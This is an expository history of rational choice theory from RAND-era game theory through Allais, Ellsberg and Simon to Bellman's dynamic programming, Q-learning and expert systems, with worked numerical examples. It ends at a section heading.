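In a game with no fixed end, a player can cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Suppose that after each round there is a probability q of another round. If both players follow this plan, the game lasts 1/(1−q) rounds on average, and Alchian expects to earn half a cent in each of them. If he defects now, he earns 1 cent and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good for him when

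½ × 1/(1−q) ≥ 1, which means q ≥ ½.

Williams is more tempted, since defecting pays him 2 cents at once and half a cent in every later round. For him, q has to be at least 2/3. Once both men are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone, so each has reason to believe the other would carry out the punishment.

This calculation is one case of the folk theorem, so named because nobody is sure who thought of it first. In any game, there is a lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The theorem is, roughly, that if the game is likely enough to continue, any pattern of play that gives every player more than this on average can be part of an equilibrium. In Flood and Dresher's game, the lowest payoffs are 0 for Alchian and half a cent for Williams. Steady cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the pattern that gives each man 60 cents. Both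 sides of their quarrel were asking for something consistent with equilibrium, although constant defection is an equilibrium too.

Nash could explain why sensible people might cooperate, but only with a theory that allows almost any behavior. Flood and Dresher still thought that people try to split the difference, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed adding this to the theory. Their experiment had only one pair of players, colleagues playing for pennies, which was too little evidence to settle the question. Experiments over the next decade gave conflicting results. Lave (1960), in a RAND paper, *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discusses studies that found little cooperation and others that found more, and attributes the conflict to differences in method between psychologists and economists.

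### Nash's bargaining solution

Alchian and Williams could dispute their shares only by punishing each other. If they had been able to talk and sign a contract, they would have had to choose among the many agreements that were better for both than no deal. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposed a way to predict such a choice.

A bargaining problem, as Nash defined it, has two parts. One is the set of all pairs of utilities that the two parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The other is the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the utilities the parties get if they don't agree. Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair of utilities from every such problem, and imposed four conditions on it.

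- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options become unavailable but the chosen agreement and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

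Nash's last condition shares its name with Arrow's, but it concerns changes in what is available rather than changes in people's rankings.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

To see why, choose the scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. A larger problem in which every pair adding up to 2 or less is feasible looks the same to both players, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). The original problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by independence its answer is also (1, 1).

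Suppose two parties have 100 units of money to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The first values money linearly, so x units have a utility of x. The second values money by its square root. This makes the second party averse to risk: 25 units for certain have a utility of 5, the same as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing. If the first party gets x, the product is

x × √(100 − x).

An equal split gives a product of 50 × 7.07, or about 354. The product is largest, at about 385, when x is 66⅔, so the first party gets about 67 units and the risk-averse party about 33.

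The reason is that the parties differ in how much they fear a breakdown. Suppose the first party demands 60 units while the second insists on an equal split. The first party would accept up to a 17% chance of getting nothing in order to get 60 instead of 50. The second would accept at most an 11% chance in order to get 50 instead of 40, so it has more reason to give way. A party also gets more if it has a better alternative to agreement. If the first party could get 20 units elsewhere after a breakdown, its share would rise to about 73.

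Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, Nash's product does not require comparing the two parties' units of utility. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement still has the largest product. But this also means that need gets no extra weight. The second party might have a square-root utility because it is poor and cannot risk a loss, and it would get less as a result. This is plausible as an account of bargaining power but hard to defend as an account of fairness.

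Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from another reasonable set of four axioms. They replaced Nash's independence condition with the requirement that a party never lose out because its opportunities improve. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. In the example, the first party gets about 62 units and the second about 38. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the product rule still follows if one replaces Nash's efficiency condition with the condition that both parties do better than at the disagreement point.

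Axioms describe an agreement but not how the players reach it. In the RAND paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) added a second way to derive his solution. He modelled the negotiation as a game in which players make moves without binding agreements, and looked for its equilibrium.

### Focal points and commitment

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked for a time at RAND, thought that game theorists left out much of what decides a bargain. In 1957 he reported how "an unscientific sample of respondents" answered some hypothetical problems. In one, two people write down claims to $100 without communicating. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each person gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of claims that adds up to $100 is a Nash equilibrium, but 36 of 40 people chose $50.

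They may simply have wanted to be fair. Another of Schelling's problems makes that explanation less likely. Three people each hold one of the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three letters in some order. If all three orders match, the holder of the first letter gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1; otherwise nobody gets anything. Most people wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 who held C and would get the smallest prize. Schelling argued that people coordinate on whatever stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. Replacing the letters with colors would leave the table of payoffs unchanged but, as Roth observes, would change the results.

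Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, also deals with the advantage of limiting one's own options. Suppose one of two people dividing $100 signs a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if he accepts less than $80. The other person can now have $20 or nothing, and does better to take the $20. Losing an option never helps someone who decides alone, but it can help against an opponent who knows the option is gone. The tactic fails if the opponent has not heard of the contract or has already signed one like it.

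A threat may lack credibility because carrying it out usually hurts whoever made it. A country might threaten to start a nuclear war unless its rival gives up a small island. If the rival believes the threat and gives in, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, since the country never has to act on its threat. But if the rival refused, the country would be better off backing down. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria by requiring strategies to remain in equilibrium at every later stage of the game, including stages that the players never reach. Schelling was more interested in how people make threats believable. One way, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", is to give up control over the outcome, for example by taking steps that raise the risk of an accidental war.

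### The fear of surprise attack

Schelling's main military example was a war that neither side wants. Suppose peace is worth 0 to each of two countries, attacking is worth −4, and waiting while the other attacks is worth −10. If each expects the other to wait, both wait. But a country that thinks the chance of the other attacking is above 40% does better to attack first, so mutual attack is also an equilibrium.

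Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial risk could grow through a "multiplier" effect, a term from the Keynesian economics in which he had trained. Two sides that do not want to attack may each fear that the other will attack out of fear. He tried to build an explicit model in which two rational players, who both understand their predicament, still fall victim to it.

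The solution is to reduce the advantage of striking first. Missiles in submarines or underground silos can survive an attack, so their owner does not need to launch them quickly. A government that can wait also has time to check whether an object on its radar is a missile, which helps with false alarms, one of the dangers in Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting the number of missiles, a conclusion that many supporters of arms control found strange. Suppose an attacker fires one missile at each of the other side's, with an even chance of destroying it. If both sides have 20 missiles, about 10 survive the attack, and the attacker might risk retaliation. If both have 200, about 100 survive. A treaty that cuts both sides from 200 to 20 could therefore make war more likely.

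### Games of incomplete information

In these examples each side knows what the other wants. The United States and the Soviet Union did not know this about each other, and the obvious way to model this leads to a regress. My best move depends on what I believe about your aims, what I think you believe about mine, what I think you believe about my beliefs, and so on.

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968, analyses games in which players may be unsure of each other's payoffs, available strategies or information. It gives each player a list of possible "types". A type specifies everything the player privately knows, including their aims and their beliefs about the others. The game begins with an imaginary lottery that assigns a type to every player. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the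 lottery's odds and can use Bayes's rule to work out how likely the other types are. A strategy gives a move for every type the player might have been. Uncertainty about the game is thus treated as uncertainty about the lottery's result, which is an early move within a larger game, and the Nash equilibria of that larger game solve the original one.

Types make it possible to calculate how the fear of surprise attack spreads. Suppose each government is equally likely to be any of ten types. The first type attacks regardless. The second attacks if it puts the chance of being attacked at 10% or more, the third at 20% or more, and so on up to 90% for the tenth. Because the first type exists, the chance is at least 10%, so the second type attacks too. That raises the chance to 20%, so the third type attacks, and so on until all ten do. Nine of the ten would have waited if they had been sure the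 other side would not attack. But if the second type's threshold had been 15%, only the first type would have attacked.

Harsanyi first presented the paper at a conference in Princeton in April 1965. He credited discussions with Selten and the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with improving it. From 1966 to 1968, he and other game theorists consulted for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a Princeton company, according to *Harsanyi, John Charles*. He therefore had the basic idea before his consultancy, but revised the paper during it.

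Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on repeated games of this kind under contract to the agency. A publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's describes their subject as gradual disarmament, in which players must learn about the game from one another's actions. The reports had a small circulation, and the work was not collected in a book until 1995. In his review of the book in *Reviews and Comments*, Sylvain Sorin recalls his frustration in 1978 at being unable to get three of the reports until a colleague gave him copies.

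They found that a player can lose an advantage by using it. Suppose a country can do forbidden weapons work at only one of two sites, and an inspector thinks each site equally likely to be the right one. Each month the country is active at one site and the inspector visits one, and afterwards the inspector learns which site was active. If the country is active at the right site while the inspector is at the other, the country gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the country always uses the right site, the inspector soon goes there every time and the gains stop. If it tosses a coin each month, its actions reveal nothing and it gains 1/4 a month on average. Aumann and Maschler's theory implies that it cannot do better over a long enough period, so it should choose sites as if it did not know which was right.

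### Players, payoffs and common knowledge

Each of these models starts with a list of separate players, each with their own utilities and choices. The argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma compares a player's two options while holding the other player's choice fixed. The argument is less convincing if both players follow the same instructions, since changing the instructions would change both choices. It can also be unclear who counts as a player. Treating a government as one player again raises Helmer's question about the Soviet Union's utility function.

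The payoffs are also fixed before play begins, so talking or playing can change what people do but not what they want. Alchian's payoffs were in cents, but he also cared how his total compared with Williams's, so the table may not have described the game he was playing. Nash and three colleagues had the same difficulty in an experiment they presented at a 1952 conference in Santa Monica. They advised experimenters to avoid symmetrical games, in which players could see an obviously fair division. A theorist can include a taste for fairness in the utilities, but then has to measure it before predicting what the player will do.

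The players must also have common knowledge of the game, meaning that everyone knows the rules and payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Harsanyi let players not know each other's aims, but they must still share a complete list of possible types. In most of the paper he also assumed that their beliefs all derive from a single set of probabilities over that list. Like Savage's small worlds, the theory cannot represent a possibility that nobody thought to include, such as an opponent whose aims are not on the list.

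## Objections raised at the time, 1953–1962

The assumptions behind these models drew objections almost at once, some from people working at or for RAND. The first well-known attack came from outside RAND, at a conference on risk that France's national research agency held in Paris in May 1952. There the economist Maurice Allais argued with Samuelson, Savage and the rest of what he called the American school.

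*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reconstructs the debate from the proceedings. Hardly any of the participants defended expected utility as a description of how people behave, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. They disputed whether a rational person ought to follow it. Allais agreed that a rational person ranks options consistently, uses known probabilities and never prefers a gamble that merely shifts probability from better prizes to worse ones. He denied that rationality required anything more, and in particular rejected the independence axiom.

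### Allais's gambles

After the conference, Allais asked readers of *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953) to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in francs, and 100 million was then worth about $285,000.

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 100 million for certain |
| B | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
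| C | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing |
| D | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees them a fortune, while B puts it at risk. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so they may as well try for D's larger prize.

No utility function fits these choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A over B means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). Choosing D over C means the opposite, that 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100).

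Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A and C each give an 11% chance of 100 million, while B and D each give an 11% chance of playing L. The remaining 89% gives 100 million in both A and B, and nothing in both C and D. Independence therefore requires matching choices in the two pairs, either A and C or B and D.

Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably value certainty for its own sake, and that the prizes in a lottery can complement each other, so that a person may value an 11% chance of 100 million differently when the other 89% would also bring 100 million. Samuelson argued that a lottery pays only one of its prizes. Allais replied that Samuelson was considering the gamble after some of the uncertainty had gone, whereas the person has to choose beforehand.

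A French engineer named Morlat gave an example at the conference that does not depend on certainty. Suppose you can swap a 50% chance of 2,000 francs for a 50% chance of a million, but the swap makes you one percentage point more likely to be guillotined. If you neither win the prize nor die, you get 1,000 francs. Many people refuse the swap if their risk of death would rise from 1% to 2%, yet accept it if the risk would rise from 49% to 50%. Under expected utility theory, the two swaps are equally good.

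Savage also chose A and D at first. He then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Under A and C, tickets 1 to 11 each pay 100 million. Under B and D, ticket 1 pays nothing and tickets 2 to 11 each pay 500 million. The other 89 tickets make no difference to either choice. Looking only at the first eleven, Savage saw that the two choices were the same, and he switched from D to C. *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes him as writing that he had "corrected an error", though he granted that, in one sense, preferences cannot be mistaken.

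The economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had chosen a convenient set of tickets. If D's 500 million went to tickets 91 to 100, every probability would stay the same, but the two choices would no longer look alike. The objection is weak because someone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities should not mind which tickets win. The larger problem for Savage is that many people who hear his argument are not persuaded. In five studies from 1968 to 1979 that Mongin reviews, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility. Some of the researchers also showed subjects arguments for and against their choices. Two of them, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, concluded that many careful and intelligent people violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection on their choices".

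### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, who soon afterwards helped to found artificial intelligence, objected to the amount of calculation the theory assumed. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon 1953), a RAND paper, first presented his model of choice by organisms of "limited computational ability". The model grew out of discussions with Norman Dalkey and three others in the summer of 1952. Simon wrote the 1953 draft as a RAND consultant, developed it at the Cowles Commission under a Navy contract, and finished it with a Ford Foundation grant.

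In the version published in 1955, Simon listed what the standard theory requires. An agent must know every possible outcome of each option, rank all the outcomes on a single scale, and know which outcome will follow or how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do or could do this in any complicated situation.

In one of his examples, an owner has three days to sell a house and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. The owner has to accept the last day's offer, which averages $16,000, and so should refuse $12,000 on the second day. That makes waiting for the second day worth about $17,300, so the owner should refuse both $12,000 and $16,000 on the first day. The calculation works backwards from the last day and requires the odds of every future offer.

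A seller who doesn't know the odds can start with a high asking price, watch what people offer, and lower the price until an offer meets it. Simon later named this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets an aspiration level. That level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. To choose this way, an agent needs a source of options, a test of whether each one is good enough, and a way to adjust the test. It does not need a complete list of options, probabilities, or an estimate of what further search would cost.

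Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play. In each of two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences when he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position and checked it against the opponent's replies.

Satisficing also works without a single scale of value. Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum for salary, for climate and for prestige, and take the first job that passes all three, without deciding how much sunshine is worth in dollars. But the choice depends on the order in which the jobs turn up. An owner who would accept $15,000 for a house will take an offer of $16,000 or $25,000, whichever comes first, so the sale does not show which price the owner prefers.

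In 1961, George Stigler defended maximization by treating search as a cost, so that a rational buyer keeps looking until another look costs more than it is likely to gain. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, pointed out that he had shown this himself in 1956. He objected that estimating the gain from another look may be harder than making the original decision.

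Milton Friedman replied that a theory needs only to predict well enough for its purpose. Economists cited the fact that people buy less of a good when its price rises, as utility maximizers would. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people following many other decision rules would also buy less, because a higher price limits what they can afford. Simon thought it better to watch firms make decisions. He also remarked that economists like Friedman believed businessmen maximize, but knew that they themselves satisficed by accepting a theory that was good enough.

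### Ellsberg's urn

Savage had shown how to infer a person's probabilities from their bets. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described bets for which this is impossible. Ellsberg began the research at Harvard in 1957 and was at RAND when it issued the paper. According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), he first tried the critique on colleagues at both places.

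An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you prefer bet 1 or bet 2, and would you prefer bet 3 or bet 4?

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose bets 1 and 4. If they were maximizing expected utility, the first choice would mean P(red) > P(black). The second would mean P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, whatever the person's utility for money. The sure-thing principle rules out this pattern because yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair.

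People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. In Ellsberg's example, one bet has exactly one chance in three of winning, while the chance for the other could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg called this lack of reliable information about probabilities "ambiguity". He expected it to matter in research and development, or against an opponent with unfamiliar tactics.

Ellsberg also proposed a rule that produces these choices. The person makes a best estimate of the chance of winning and also considers the lowest chance that seems reasonable. Each bet then gets the score

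ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable chance),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Suppose the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, and ρ is ¼. Bets 1 and 2 score 4/12 and 1/12, and bets 3 and 4 score 5/12 and 8/12, so the person picks 1 and 4. If a few draws from the urn raise their confidence, the scores within each pair move closer together. At ρ = 1 the rule is ordinary expected utility.

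Ellsberg put choices like these to other decision theorists. Some, including Samuelson, followed the axioms. Marschak and Dalkey, who had both helped to identify the independence condition, cheerfully violated them. Savage also violated them and, on reflection, wanted to stand by his choices, though Ellsberg added that he had been reluctant to test him again.

He imagined a defender of Savage complaining that the rule counts bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already allows for them. The person in his example answered that the estimate rests on very little, and that when the stakes are high it is sensible to ask how badly things might go if the estimate is wrong.

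A better argument for the defence builds on a footnote in which Ellsberg noted that people might choose differently if they could randomize. Anyone who may pick the colour can toss a coin between black and yellow, which gives exactly one chance in three of winning, the same as red, whatever is in the urn. But this works only for someone who can choose which side of an uncertainty to bet on, and a general facing an unfamiliar opponent usually can't.

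According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, which draws on Savage's correspondence, Savage kept defending his axioms as a standard for rational choice but said he would seriously consider a more realistic set if his critics could supply one.

### Preferences with gaps

Robert Aumann thought completeness the most questionable axiom of utility theory because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed the kind of theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned but not pursued.

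Suppose a person judges jobs by two utility functions, one that gives more weight to salary and one that gives more weight to climate. They prefer one job to another only if both functions favour it. A job on the coast scores 1 on the first function and 8 on the second. The same job with a raise scores 2 and 9, and a job in a cold city scores 5 and 3. This person prefers the coast job with the raise to the one without it, but has no preference between the city job and either version of the coast job. This is different from indifference, because if they were indifferent between the city job and the coast job without the raise, they would prefer the coast job with the raise to the city job.

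Aumann showed that a single utility function can still respect every preference the person has. Adding the two scores gives 9 for the coast job, 11 for the coast job with the raise and 8 for the city job. Counting the first score three times gives 11, 15 and 18. Both totals rank the coast job higher with the raise than without it, and someone who maximizes either total will never take a job they consider worse than another on offer. But the first total ranks the city job last and the second ranks it first, and the person has neither preference. An observer who knows only one of the totals therefore cannot tell which of its rankings reflect the person's actual preferences.

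A further theorem in the paper was false as stated. Aumann's 1964 correction gave conditions under which it holds, one of which is that a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, as in the job example. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2001), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a full counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their version replaces the single utility function with a set of them, and an agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

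Economists who treat preference and choice as the same thing can deny that such gaps exist. On their view, someone who tosses a coin to decide between a job on the coast and one in the city has shown that they prefer whichever job they end up taking. Later arguments about advanced AI also equate preference with choice.

### What economists kept

Economists continued to treat expected utility as the definition of rational choice. Savage's response to Allais, that people who break the axioms may simply be making mistakes, made this easier. Simon thought mathematics also had a lot to do with it. More economists were learning it after the war, and the theory gave two generations of them formal problems to work on, which delayed their encounter with how firms make decisions. He admitted admiring this work and having contributed to it.

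The need to calculate did change practice in management science, which has to produce decisions that a firm can use. Simon described two ways to do this. One can find the best decision in a simplified model, or a good enough decision in a more realistic one. In 1960 he and three colleagues used the first approach to plan a factory's output when orders fluctuate. They assumed that costs rise with the square of any deviation from a target. Under that assumption, a linear formula gives the best plan, and the only information it requires about future sales is their expected value. Simon called the result optimal for the simplified world and, at best, satisfactory for the real one.

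Allais's gambles became central to decision theory only in the late 1970s, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used variations on them to study how people actually choose. Economists then developed alternatives to expected utility that fit the results better. As Mongin points out, this work mostly left aside Allais's question of whether a rational person has to obey the independence axiom.

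## How artificial intelligence adopted the rational agent, 1952–2000

Allais and Ellsberg asked people to make one choice at a time, but an inventory manager or an air force makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the options that remain. Simon's house seller could work backwards through three days of offers by hand, but most such problems are far larger. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a general method for solving them at RAND, and AI researchers later adopted both the method and its vocabulary.

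### Dynamic programming

Bellman, then a Stanford professor, spent the summer of 1949 as a consultant at RAND. A colleague, Ed Paxson, suggested that he work on "multistage decision processes", according to the autobiography excerpted by Dreyfus in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman recalled that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The dates don't fit, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had published *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming* in 1952. Bellman was on RAND's staff from 1953 to 1965, and RAND lists more than 300 documents by him, according to INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*.

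*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) includes a problem about two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each time the owner sends the machine into a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks down for good. Bellman had come across the equation for this problem in "multi-strike analysis", so the machine may originally have represented a bomber.

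Suppose Anaconda holds 100 kg of gold, and the machine has a 90% chance of extracting 20% of it. Bonanza holds 300 kg, and the machine has a 60% chance of extracting 30%. The next dig would yield an average of 18 kg in Anaconda or 54 kg in Bonanza. But if the machine breaks down, the owner loses everything it could have mined later. Bellman showed that the owner should divide each mine's expected yield by the chance of a breakdown there and choose the mine with the higher result. This gives 180 for Anaconda and 135 for Bonanza, so the machine should start in Anaconda. After two successful digs, Anaconda holds only 64 kg and its result falls to 115, so the machine should move to Bonanza.

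The equation's solution is a rule for what to do in each situation. This intrigued Bellman, who had never seen an equation whose solution was easiest to state that way. He called a sequence of decisions a policy, then pointed out that nobody has to write out the sequence in advance, because a rule that gives a decision for the current state is enough. AI researchers now use "policy" for such a rule, and often for the trained model that follows it.

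Bellman based the method on his principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. With five options at each of ten stages, there are almost ten million sequences to compare. But if the system can be in only 20 states, the method can start at the last stage, find the best option in each state, and work backwards, evaluating only 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 options. When a RAND colleague complained that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman agreed and said it was not even precise.

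### The Bellman equation

A problem at RAND about when to inspect and replace parts of a factory machine led to Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. For a process with no fixed end, the equation now named after Bellman is

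V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

- s is the current state, and s′ is a possible next state.
- a is an action, and maxₐ means choosing the action that makes the bracket largest.
- r(s, a) is the reward, the immediate payoff from taking action a in state s.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and Σ means adding up over all possible next states.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.
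- V(s) is the value of state s, the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can get from there.

Bellman called V the "return", while later writers call it the value function. His 1957 paper studied the average gain per stage over a long run, without discounting.

As an example, take a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 a week and has an even chance of being worn by the next week. A worn machine earns 3 a week and stays worn if the owner keeps running it. A repair takes a week and costs 4, after which the machine is good again. Let γ be 0.8. If the owner repairs the machine whenever it is worn, then

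V(good) = 10 + 0.8 × [½V(good) + ½V(worn)]

V(worn) = −4 + 0.8 × V(good).

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(good) = 30 and V(worn) = 20. To check that repairing is the best policy, suppose the owner runs the worn machine for one more week instead. That gives 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19, which is less than 20. So the owner should repair it, even though this loses 4 now and running it would earn 3.

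The answer changes if the factory is about to close. With one week left, a good machine is worth 10 and a worn one 3. With two weeks left, running a worn machine gives 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, while repairing it gives −4 + 0.8 × 10 = 4. Repairing is better only with three or more weeks left. Repeating this calculation for longer periods brings the values ever closer to 30 and 20, so it is also a way to solve the equation.

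Bellman also suggested guessing a policy and then improving it. If the owner never repairs anything, a worn machine is worth 15 and a good one about 26.7. A single repair would then be worth −4 + 0.8 × 26.7, or about 17.3. Since this is more than 15, the owner should switch to repairing.

The discount factor is also part of the goal. If γ were 0.6, the best policy would be never to repair the machine, even with the same payoffs.

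Real problems have many more states. In Bellman's factory, the state records how many items the machine has made since the last inspection of each possible source of failure. Ten sources with 100 possible counts each give 10²⁰ states. The equation also requires the probabilities, which the owner of a new machine may not know.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning deals with unknown probabilities by trial and error. One of its best-known methods, Q-learning, comes from the thesis that Chris Watkins submitted at Cambridge in May 1989. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. Each time it acts, it receives a reward r, sees the next state s′, and updates the estimate:

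new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − old Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the learner currently values repairing a worn machine at 10 and its best action with a good machine at 25. It repairs a worn machine for 4 and now has a good one. This experience implies a value of −4 + 0.8 × 25 = 16, so if α is ½, the estimate rises from 10 to 13. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α gradually, its estimates approach the correct values even though it never knows the probabilities.

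Andrew Barto, who had been developing reinforcement learning in the United States with Richard Sutton, was on sabbatical in Cambridge that spring. Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that Barto commented on a draft and became his examiner. The three of them then wrote two papers connecting Barto and Sutton's methods to Markov decision processes and dynamic programming. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning as a simple, direct way to control a system whose workings are not fully known. In his introduction to a journal issue on reinforcement learning, Sutton called it "the whole AI problem in a microcosm", because it concerns an agent that learns to achieve a goal by interacting with its world. The learner takes the reward as given, so the method offers no protection against a badly chosen reward.

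### Heuristic search and expert systems

Most early AI researchers made little use of Bellman's equation or expected utility. In 1956 Simon and two RAND employees, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. It could not try every possible proof, so it used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking promising steps. Like Simon's satisficing seller, it stopped at the first result that was good enough.

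In AI's early idea of rationality, an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) traces this idea to John McCarthy in 1958 and Newell in 1981. It suits goals that are either achieved or not, such as finding a proof, but it gives a doctor little help, since no treatment is guaranteed to work and some cures are worse than others. In the 1970s, Feldman and Sproull's *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence* proposed that AI programs maximize expected utility. Some people worried that a single number might rule out the best strategy. Feldman and Sproull replied that every acceptable strategy is equivalent to maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

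Some early programs for medical diagnosis used probabilities. Covering every combination of ten diseases and ten findings takes more than a million probabilities. Assuming that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, and that the findings are independent of each other given the disease, reduces this to 109. A program built on these assumptions diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90% of cases, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians, according to Henrion, Breese and Horvitz in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*. But many of the early programs were awkward to use, and critics found the assumptions too crude. Enthusiasm had faded by the early 1970s.

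Researchers turned to rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections. Each rule linked findings to a conclusion and had a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1, which measured how strongly the findings counted against or for that conclusion. MYCIN's developers meant these factors to approximate probabilities, but in effect the system treated all infections as equally common.

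That can be a serious mistake. Mononucleosis and the much rarer Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph node biopsy. Suppose mononucleosis is 100 times as common, and a certain pattern appears in 10% of its cases and in 90% of Hodgkin's cases. A patient with the pattern is still about 11 times as likely to have mononucleosis as Hodgkin's disease.

Rules also make it hard to reason about competing causes. A sneezing person may have a cold or an allergy. A cat in the room makes an allergy more likely and a cold less likely, although the cat has no effect on colds. Bayes's theorem produces this result automatically, whereas a rule-based system needs an extra rule for it.

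In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed the alternatives. They presented belief networks, diagrams that show which uncertain facts bear directly on which others. With these, a programmer can avoid both specifying a million numbers and assuming that almost everything is independent. An influence diagram adds decisions and a utility. In one of their examples, a patient with heart disease must decide whether to have a test and then whether to have surgery. The diagram shows what the patient will know at each decision, and how the utility depends on years of life, quality of life and cost. A program can then find the choices with the highest expected utility, using that patient's own trade-offs.

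Influence diagrams came from decision analysis, a consulting profession that developed in the 1960s to help managers and officials apply expected utility. Its practitioners found that clients learned more from seeing which assumptions mattered than from the recommended decision. Clients could also reject the recommendation. When a program acts on its own calculations, no one can reject the decision first, so a mistake in its utilities leads directly to a bad action.

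### The rational agent in the textbooks

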